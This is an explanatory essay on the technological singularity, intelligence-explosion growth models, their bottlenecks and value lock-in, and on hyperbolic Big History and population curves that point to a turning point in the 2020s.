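# Value lock-in and the end of evolutionary development after a technological singularity

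## What the question means and the main answers to it

A technological singularity is a period in which technology changes so fast that earlier patterns of development no longer hold. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it by taking over the research that produces new technology, including better AI. By some estimates, a century of progress would take place in a decade. At that speed, civilisation might have little left to discover within a few generations. Writers disagree about what would follow. Values and institutions might settle into a form that lasts for millions of years, which philosophers call value lock-in. Competition might instead keep changing everything, in directions that nobody chose. A third possibility is that nobody would be left.

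Much of the disagreement arises because "singularity", "evolution" and "lock-in" each have several meanings, and a claim that is plausible under one can be plainly false under another.

### Singularity

The term "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958). Ulam paraphrases a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Just before this, he quotes von Neumann directly on a different worry, that humanity's interests might shift and "the present curiosities in science may cease". Neither remark mentions intelligent machines.

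The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he believed human survival depended on building one early.

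An intelligence explosion now usually means very rapid growth in AI ability once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sorts the possible cases in *Three types of intelligence explosion* by what AI has to improve for growth to be self-reinforcing: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

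The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the singularity a limit on prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded", after which developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within a century. Vinge based his argument on differences in speed. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, at the rate animals breed and die. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

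In mathematics a singularity is something more exact, a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or ceases to have a definite value. Ordinary exponential growth, with its fixed doubling time, never gets there. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to a finite total, and the quantity passes every finite level before a definite date. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an example. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that every successor can do the same. By an outside clock the generations take

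2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After ten generations, which take slightly less than four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as the first and about 2.6 times as intelligent. Infinitely many generations would take exactly four years. Chalmers points out that such infinities are physically impossible. The argument still gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence to rise towards their physical limits, and human brains are probably far below those limits.

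Runaway machine intelligence, a break in predictability and a point on a growth curve are therefore separate ideas, and a person can accept any one of them without the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that the strong versions of such ideas contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer hardware to 2099 assumes that minds cleverer than ours will appear before then without speeding up the trend or making the world harder to forecast.

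A singularity could be unpredictable while it happens and still lead to a fairly predictable state afterwards. If instead nobody can foresee anything beyond the arrival of superhuman intelligence, there is no point in asking whether values will settle. Yudkowsky illustrates this view with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still guess who will win. In *The Future of Humanity* (2007), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that we may not know where a traveller will be one hour into a journey, yet know where she will be after five. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the example of a roulette ball, which moves wildly while the wheel spins but always drops into a slot. These analogies show that short-term confusion is compatible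 with a predictable outcome, but not that history has stable end states.

### Evolution

Biologists explain most adaptation by selection, in which the genes that reproduce fastest spread. The same logic applies to anything that varies and gets copied or enlarged according to how well it does, including customs, religions, firms and computer programs. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) gives farming as an example. Agriculture led larger groups to live close together, large groups did better with hierarchical government, and values probably shifted from favouring equality towards accepting rank, without any need for genetic change.

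Big History uses the word differently again. Its practitioners treat the history of the universe, life and humanity as one sequence of increasingly complex stages. In Bostrom's chronology, the oldest undisputed fossils are about 3.5 billion years old, cells with a nucleus took some 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler ones, and the first multicellular organisms took another 1.4 billion. He puts the appearance of *Homo sapiens* at about 100,000 years ago and the start of farming at 10,000 years ago. The intervals shrink, and the physicist Alexander Panov has fitted a curve to a similar list. But this pattern may have no single cause. Galaxies, for example, formed through gravity and cooling, without selection among competitors.

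Any of these processes could stop while the others carried on. If parents chose every gene their children received, selection among human genes would largely give way to design, but companies and armies would compete as hard as before. A world state might suppress all rivalry between cultures and firms, but bacteria would still evolve resistance to its drugs. Development in the Big History sense might also end, with invention complete and no new stage to come, in a world full of digital minds (minds that run on computers, whether designed as AI or copied from human brains). That world would still be about as Darwinian as a world can be, because the minds that copied themselves most eagerly would crowd out the rest.

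### AGI, technological maturity and the singleton

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term for AI that can match or beat any given human at every task, on both quality and cost. This is a lower bar than Good's because it requires only roughly human ability. Their argument for lock-in doesn't depend on anything more capable, so doubting that an intelligence explosion will happen does not refute it.

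Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which civilisation has invented essentially every important technology. Bostrom's reason for expecting civilisation to reach it is his Technological Completion Conjecture: if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Research priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected capability becomes easier to obtain as related knowledge grows, until even a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of work to produce, or work might continue for ever without happening to produce it. Effort might also stop early, in which case the conjecture would not apply. Maturity describes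 only what a civilisation is able to do, so two mature civilisations with the same technology might differ in every other respect, including how they use it.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom, who introduced the term, requires in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that this power be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nothing could challenge. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton does not have to be a government. If every advanced culture independently arrived at the same basic values, Bostrom would count them together as one agency. He would do the same if a moral code spread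 everywhere because its followers favoured one another over everyone else.

All of these arrangements can solve coordination problems on a global scale, and selection is one such problem. A singleton could change which variants succeed. Evolution would then continue, but towards ends that somebody had set.

### What counts as lock-in

There are three main proposals for what must be true of a civilisation before its future counts as locked in.

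For the philosopher Toby Ord, lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". *The precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term potential, classifies catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) uses a narrower condition based on Bostrom's concept of a singleton. If an AGI singleton exists and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in, and the lock-in is global if it covers all life that originated on Earth.

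Two years later Riedel, with Finnveden and Shulman, replaced both ideas with one about uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still realistically possible. Global value lock-in is the special case in which powerful actors might have ended up with many different values beforehand, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt one from outside it. This condition must last for millions of years and make a large difference to how good the future is, but it need not be permanent.

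Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe lock-in as a sharp fall in an imagined observer's uncertainty about a civilisation's future. The observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows how they tend to develop, but still has to treat the weather and the genes of unborn people as chance. Our own uncertainty would be a poor measure because it might only reflect our ignorance.

One case shows how the definitions differ. Suppose that a council rules the whole world, its members never age, and loyal AGI systems carry out its orders. The council has made one religion compulsory. It could repeal the law but never will, because its members are believers. Under Ord's definition, whether the religion is locked in depends on whose options count, since the council could easily change the law but it would be nearly impossible for anyone else to do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject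 Ord's wording for this reason. They add that the answer is even less clear when those in power are artificial minds built to dislike certain changes, because it is uncertain whether a machine is able to do what its makers ensured it would never want to do. Under Riedel's earlier condition, the religion is clearly locked in if the council itself is an AGI, but the condition does not strictly apply if the council is human. Under the definition by uncertainty, the religion is clearly locked in either way, provided that it might have lost before the council took power. MacAskill regards rulers who could change course but won't as among the central cases that the concept should cover.

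If the same world were divided between two councils, under a treaty that AGI systems enforced on both, there would be no singleton, so Riedel's condition would fail. But an informed observer might be as sure as before about how the next million years would go.

The definition by uncertainty handles both cases best, but it has two weaknesses. It does not distinguish between a dictator who fixes the first idea that comes to mind and a society that is willing to change its mind but unlikely to, because it has deliberated for so long. It also sets no threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large the fall must be. MacAskill concludes that lock-in differs only in degree from ordinary path-dependence, the dependence of later outcomes on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. He guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third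 this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This is a personal judgement, not based on a model, but someone who shares it can take lock-in seriously while expecting most of the future to stay open.

### Five claims about the long run

Life on Earth could last for millions of years, and life in space plausibly for trillions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list five claims about what will happen to intelligent life in that time:

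1. Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within the next million years.
2. Darwinian pressures will spread intelligent life through the stars and rapidly push it towards maximal reproductive fitness.
3. Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
4. The future will stay unpredictable for good, so that at no point could anyone foresee what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
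5. Many features of society could become stable for millions or trillions of years, in any of many different forms, and early events will decide which.

Later sections weigh the evidence on these five claims, which conflict less than the list suggests. Near-certain extinction, Darwinian expansion and moral convergence all imply that the far future is more or less settled today. If so, lock-in as defined by uncertainty would have little effect, because hardly any uncertainty is left to remove. The stability claim concerns only what is feasible. A civilisation able to fix any of many sets of values might still drift towards the fittest, reason its way to the best, or destroy itself first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who defend the stability claim, accept this. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, and allow that someone could reasonably argue for extinction, Darwinian expansion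 or moral convergence as the probable outcome.

The Darwinian claim is also narrower than the worry behind it. It is about reproductive fitness, but states, firms and programs can displace one another without reproducing in any biological sense. Guive Assadi's term "evolutionary future" covers the wider case, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Proof that an institution could preserve its values for a million years would not rule out such a future, because the institution would still have to come into existence and survive its competitors.

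## How centuries of development could fit into decades

The idea that a century of progress could fit into a decade comes from growth economics, in which researchers produce ideas that make everyone's work more productive. If machines could do the research, the supply of researchers would depend on how many chips people built and how well the software ran, and both grow far faster than the human population. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quantify this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. To convey the pace, they imagine the century after 1925 running ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have taken place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929.

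### The idea-production equation

In their model, technology improves at the rate

Ȧ/A = α S^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, so the left-hand side is technology's proportional growth rate. S is research effort, measured by the number of researchers, and α is a constant that represents the general productivity of research. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

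λ is below 1 because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at ¾, so that a hundred times as many researchers would speed up progress only about thirtyfold. β reflects the fact that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. They take its value, 2.4, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the years 1930 to 2015. With that value, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve to less than a fifth of what it was.

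Technology can grow at a steady rate only if extra researchers exactly make up for harder ideas. Writing g_S for the growth rate of research effort and g_A for that of technology, this requires

λ g_S = β g_A, so g_A = (λ/β) g_S.

In the long run, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the growth rate of research effort and doesn't depend on α or the number of researchers. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which gives technological growth of 1.25% a year. If effort grew by 40% a year, technology would eventually grow by 12.5% a year, and each decade would bring as much progress as a century does now.

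If research effort simply switched from 4% annual growth to 40%, progress would speed up gradually, and the equation gives only about 30 years' worth in the first ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a full century of progress would fit into the decade if effort first jumped 21.5-fold and then grew by 40% a year, a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort rose smoothly instead, they estimate that it would have to double every year, which is roughly a thousandfold increase over the decade. Solving the equation exactly gives about 80 years of progress at that rate, but the shortfall matters little because the projected increases for AI are many millions-fold.

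### How fast AI research effort could grow

Those projections start from trends as of March 2025. The computation used to train the largest models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. The cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the stock of chips available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the last two figures and conclude that the number of copies of a given model that companies could run was growing 25-fold a year.

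Growth in AI research effort makes little difference to total research effort while AI's share is negligible. But if AI effort grew 25-fold a year, it would go from 1% of human research effort to equalling it within a year and a half. After that, total effort would grow at nearly the AI rate, and the size of the speed-up would depend on how long the growth lasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two scenarios for the decade after AI reaches parity with human researchers.

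| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | none | 2× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computation for running models | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | 5× | 25× |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million× | 100 trillion× |

In the conservative scenario, power shortages have already stopped training runs from getting bigger, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still rises ten-million-fold, which they calculate is enough for over 300 years of progress. They then multiply the required effort by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which leaves a margin of about a thousandfold. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade, or far more, is "more likely than not", provided nobody agrees to slow AI down. They also think AI will probably reach parity within two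 decades.

The projection depends mainly on the assumptions that AI effort can replace human effort throughout research, including manual work and the use of instruments, and that exponents estimated from past data still hold far outside the range of that data. The effective number of researchers has grown about twentyfold since 1930, but the conservative scenario applies the same equation to an increase 500,000 times as large.

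### Whether AI would accelerate its own improvement

The aggressive scenario adds a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms used to make AI, without needing more chips. Most inventions speed up their own improvement only slightly and briefly. The first office photocopiers, for example, presumably helped engineers design the next ones faster, but this did not lead to runaway progress in photocopiers. For the AI loop to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort would have to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that such a loop would produce accelerating progress.

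In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Good, Chalmers and others rely on the claim that self-improving machines would keep growing rapidly in ability over many generations, but give little evidence for it. He notes that research problems get harder, that a single slow component can hold back a whole system, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced much slower gains in performance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) partly answers this by arguing that hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers would probably have more than a negligible effect on progress, even if research does get harder. That is a good reason to expect a large boost, but the boost could fade, and Thorstad disputes the claim that it would be self-reinforcing.

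Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this dispute into something measurable. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. It would do so if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1;
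- the response of AI ability to more efficient algorithms, about 6.5 on their scale;
- the response of research effort to more capable AI, which nobody has measured well.

The last number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. One point separates Claude Opus 4.7 from Claude Opus 4.8, both made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and the company's models have gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit. Together, these figures imply a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably well below the required 15%. But the gain per point seems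 to be rising. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

A shortage of computing power could also break the loop. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and more thinking may be a poor substitute for these experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that researchers could substitute for almost none of the computation. They warn that this result depends heavily on how one models AI research.

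Most of this does not affect the conservative scenario, which does not need the loop. That scenario is more vulnerable to another finding that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, that algorithmic improvements have helped mainly in very large training runs. If so, the 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency might not continue once training runs stopped growing. Even if the gain disappeared entirely, computation for running models would still double every year, and research effort would grow a thousandfold over the decade. That is about what the equation alone requires, with no margin for slow experiments.

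### Experiments that nobody can hurry

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026), a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks what would hold science back if AI were better and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that a computer can do. Some of the limits are physical. Particle accelerators have limited hours, laboratories can make only so many materials, and some events happen only once. Capable AI would make it easier to choose experiments and check their results, but reasoning alone cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Someone must also decide which risks to accept and answer for the decision.

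MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that experiments would slow things down, but offer several reasons why a century of progress could still fit into a decade. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology might advance fast enough to make up for a standstill in particle physics. With abundant machine thinking, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best experiments and analysing the data, which would make each experiment more valuable. People whose desk work machines had taken over could run more experiments in parallel, and simulations could replace some. DeBardeleben accepts that a good simulation can eliminate many candidates before anyone tests them, but points out that researchers can trust it only as far as real measurements have confirmed it.

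The argument from averages supports fast progress better than it supports an early end to progress, because a civilisation reaches technological maturity only when its slowest important field does. It could finish most of mathematics in a few years and still wait decades for the results of long medical trials.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less optimistic version of the equation, based on a point they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing AI workforce might first take on the research that can be divided up, until only experiments that must be done in sequence are left. To model this, they make technological growth depend on the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort then raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. This is still a thirteenfold acceleration, but the calculation leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. When that is included,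 they concede, the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". The dispute therefore depends less on the size of the AI workforce than on how much research can be done at the same time.

### The industrial explosion

Machines might build more laboratories, which would allow more experiments. At present, adding machines to an economy eventually stops helping, because people have to operate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, industry could extract its own materials and build its own factories, power plants, chips and robots without running short of labour. They call this rapid and sustained expansion an industrial explosion. In early 2025 they judged general-purpose robots about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person", but expected better AI to improve control and mass production to cut costs. They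 compare the expected fall in costs to that of solar power, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots. In the last stage, nanotechnology might allow physical labour to double in days. They expect the process to start later than the intelligence explosion and run more slowly. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do so. Robots also take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI.

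AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates the speed of the robot stage from the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. It uses them to calculate how much of today's output a fully automated economy would need to build a copy of itself, and estimates that physical output would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. A guest on Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* gets a similar rate with the same method, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Both estimates start from an economy that is already fully automated, so they leave out the time it would take to automate the last jobs, which many economists think is the hard part.

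### Tasks that resist automation

Economists call the jobs that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. How far more of one task can make up for less of another depends on a number σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, output stays finite even when machines do some of the tasks infinitely well. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks which account for a share s of costs, while nothing else changes. Output then rises by the factor

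(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is ½, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. All the work that people do at computers accounts for roughly a third of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 50%. With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, that second gain would be below 20%.

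The same reasoning applies to research. Benjamin Jones, another economist, has argued that bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automates much of research and development. At a σ of 0.3, the formula implies that machines would have to take over more than 99% of research, measured by cost, to raise research output tenfold. But this assumes that the displaced researchers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ), and automating 80% would be enough. The result therefore depends a good deal on how well displaced researchers can do other work, such as whether a mathematician can run a chemistry experiment.

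Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas speed up automation and automation speeds up the search for ideas. If machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in American private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These results are preliminary, and some of the historical data come from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when.

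Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, disputes the timing. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will arrive earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Their views are closer than their forecasts suggest, because the economists' model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that faster growth has to wait until the vast majority of weak links have gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse's industrial explosion begins after that wait, and nobody has good evidence on how long it will last. If it lasts decades, the compression may still happen, but by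 then AI would have been far better than people at most intellectual work for a long time.

### The pace in 2026

Mathematics is an example of research without a physical bottleneck. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, their combined work would have come to about 100 years.

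OpenAI staff steered the work by giving groups of agents different versions of the problem, moving agents over from other problems after an early success on the related Euler equations, and passing useful insights between groups. They had also heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges the company acted on knowledge of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies this. The dispute concerns credit and hardly affects the evidence on speed, since the agents still had to produce a proof that passed the check.

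In October the company also gave about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of computation by the company's ChatGPT Pro service. DeBardeleben notes that reviewing, correcting and absorbing such results is now the slow part. He also tracks a public table of the largest known networks of certain kinds. By 7 October 2026, contributors had set new records that year for 80 of its 126 entries, though nobody has shown that AI caused the surge.

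The evidence on AI research itself is less clear. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record. More computing power may explain part of that, and nobody knows how many human days an agent day is worth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of choices that arise in AI research, in which a Claude model from April 2026 beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for 2025 models. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three.

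This pattern fits both views. Believers in weak links would predict huge gains in a few self-contained tasks and little change in the economy as a whole. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, much the same should happen before parity, and most of the three years in the survey came before the current models. A better test would be whether progress accelerates sharply in a field such as drug development, where researchers have to wait for results from the physical world.

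### Forecasts

Forecasters have moved to earlier dates for at least one milestone, AI that can do AI research by itself. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 at 60%. He has a stake in the company's success, and building a successor is a lower bar than AGI. A panel convened in August 2025 by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, considered a stronger sign of acceleration, whether the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The median expert gave the tripling a 20% chance, Cunningham and colleagues report, and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, gave it 8%. Both of the panel's estimates predate the results of 2026.

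AGI might also arrive well before progress speeds up this much. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how likely technological progress was to become explosive within two years and within thirty years of human-level AI. The median answers were 20% and 80%. The researchers were also asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

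## Historical curves that point to a singularity and then a slowdown

The case for a compressed century of progress starts from current trends in chips and algorithms. A separate argument for a turning point in our time comes from Big History and uses hardly any recent data. It starts from a list of major turning points in the development of life and civilisation. The intervals between them shrink so regularly that a simple curve fitted to their frequency reaches infinity on a definite date, usually in the first half of this century. Several people who calculated such dates expect development to slow down afterwards, perhaps for good.

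### Two lists of turning points

Theodore Modis in Geneva and Panov in Moscow compiled the best-known lists in the early 2000s without knowing of each other's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made Modis's list famous in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil's version has 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way, which Modis puts at 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Panov's list has 20, from the origin of life 4 billion years ago, through the first stone tools, farming and the first states, to the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

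Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same kind of curve to both. He first turned the intervals into rates. If 1,000 years pass between one milestone and the next, for example, the rate at the earlier date is 0.001 shifts a year. He then searched for the end date that brought the rates closest to a hyperbola, a curve on which the rate equals a constant divided by the time left. He obtained

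y = 2.054/(2029 − t) for the Modis–Kurzweil list, and

y = 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's,

where t is the calendar year and y is the number of shifts per year. R², the share of the variation in the rates that the curve accounts for, is 0.9989 for the first list and 0.9991 for the second. Korotayev had also let the power of the time left vary, and the best values were 1.003 and 1.01, so he rounded both to 1.

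With the constant rounded to 2, the first formula gives a rate of one shift per billion years two billion years ago, one per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. This growth is faster than exponential, though Kurzweil calls it exponential. Whenever the rate doubles, the speed at which it rises quadruples, whereas on an exponential curve that speed would only double.

### Seven shifts in the last century

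Suppose that a milestone occurs 100 years before the end date. The rate is then 2/100 a year, so the next milestone comes 50 years later. At that point 50 years are left, and the following interval lasts 25 years. Each interval uses up about half the time remaining:

100 → 50 → 25 → 12.5 → 6.3 → 3.1 → 1.6 → 0.8 years.

About seven shifts on the scale of farming or the Industrial Revolution would therefore fit between 100 years and one year before the date. Another seven would fit between one year and three days before it, and infinitely many would fit in the last three days.

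The number of shifts depends on the list of milestones. Panov estimates that each interval in his list is shorter than the last by a factor of 2.67, which gives about five shifts instead of seven. The constant also depends on where in each interval the rate is taken. Korotayev takes it at the start, and he notes that taking it in the middle would bring the constant nearer to 1. This would not change the spacing of the milestones.

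Such a sequence cannot reach its end, because a great change takes time to spread through a population of animals, people or machines. Panov, in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, calls the singularity "only a mathematical artifact", since no real quantity can become infinite. He concludes that a law which has held for about four billion years must give way to a different one near the singularity date. For December 2026, the curves already imply rates that seem implausible, with about one epochal shift a year for the Modis–Kurzweil list and one every two weeks for Panov's.

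But we can't tell from the hyperbola what will replace it. The actual rate must fall below the curve at some point, and it could then keep rising, for instance exponentially, level off at a high value, decline slowly or collapse. Because infinite progress is impossible, the rate can't follow the curve all the way to the singularity, but that isn't evidence for a slowdown. Korotayev's main evidence for a slowdown is another hyperbolic trend, which ended half a century ago.

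### The population curve

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, also fitted a hyperbola, using 24 estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That day is von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice was a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported when the paper appeared that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. He wanted to draw attention to the problem of population growth.

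In the model behind the curve, von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that larger human populations are better at staying alive because people communicate and cooperate. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. The economist Michael Kremer later argued, similarly, that more people means more inventors, and that better technology lets the world support more people.

Korotayev uses a simplified version of the formula, in which the population in millions is 215,000/(2027 − t). It fits estimates for the years 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996. For 2026 it gives 215 billion people. The real figure is about 8.2 billion according to the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), or 8.3 billion according to IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026), so the formula's result is now about 26 times the real population.

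Sources disagree about when the population left the curve. Korotayev says the early 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also puts the break in the 1990s. The dates differ mostly because the growth rate left the curve before the total population did. Annual growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. On the simplified hyperbola, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so it should have reached 14% by 2020. The total took longer to show the change because it had been above the original formula's figure. In 1970 there were about 3.7 billion people, compared with about 3.3 billion under the formula.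 Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that the population was still above the formula's figure in 1994. The formula's figure overtook it soon afterwards.

The break happened because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or lack of room. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for that choice. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

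Korotayev thinks the rate of great changes should depend on the size of the population. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin showing that, during human history, the population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 from one of Panov's turning points to the next, while the intervals between them shrank by about the same factor. The rate of great changes was therefore roughly proportional to the number of people, as it would be if more people produced more inventions. When population growth stopped being hyperbolic, the rate of great changes should have stopped growing hyperbolically too.

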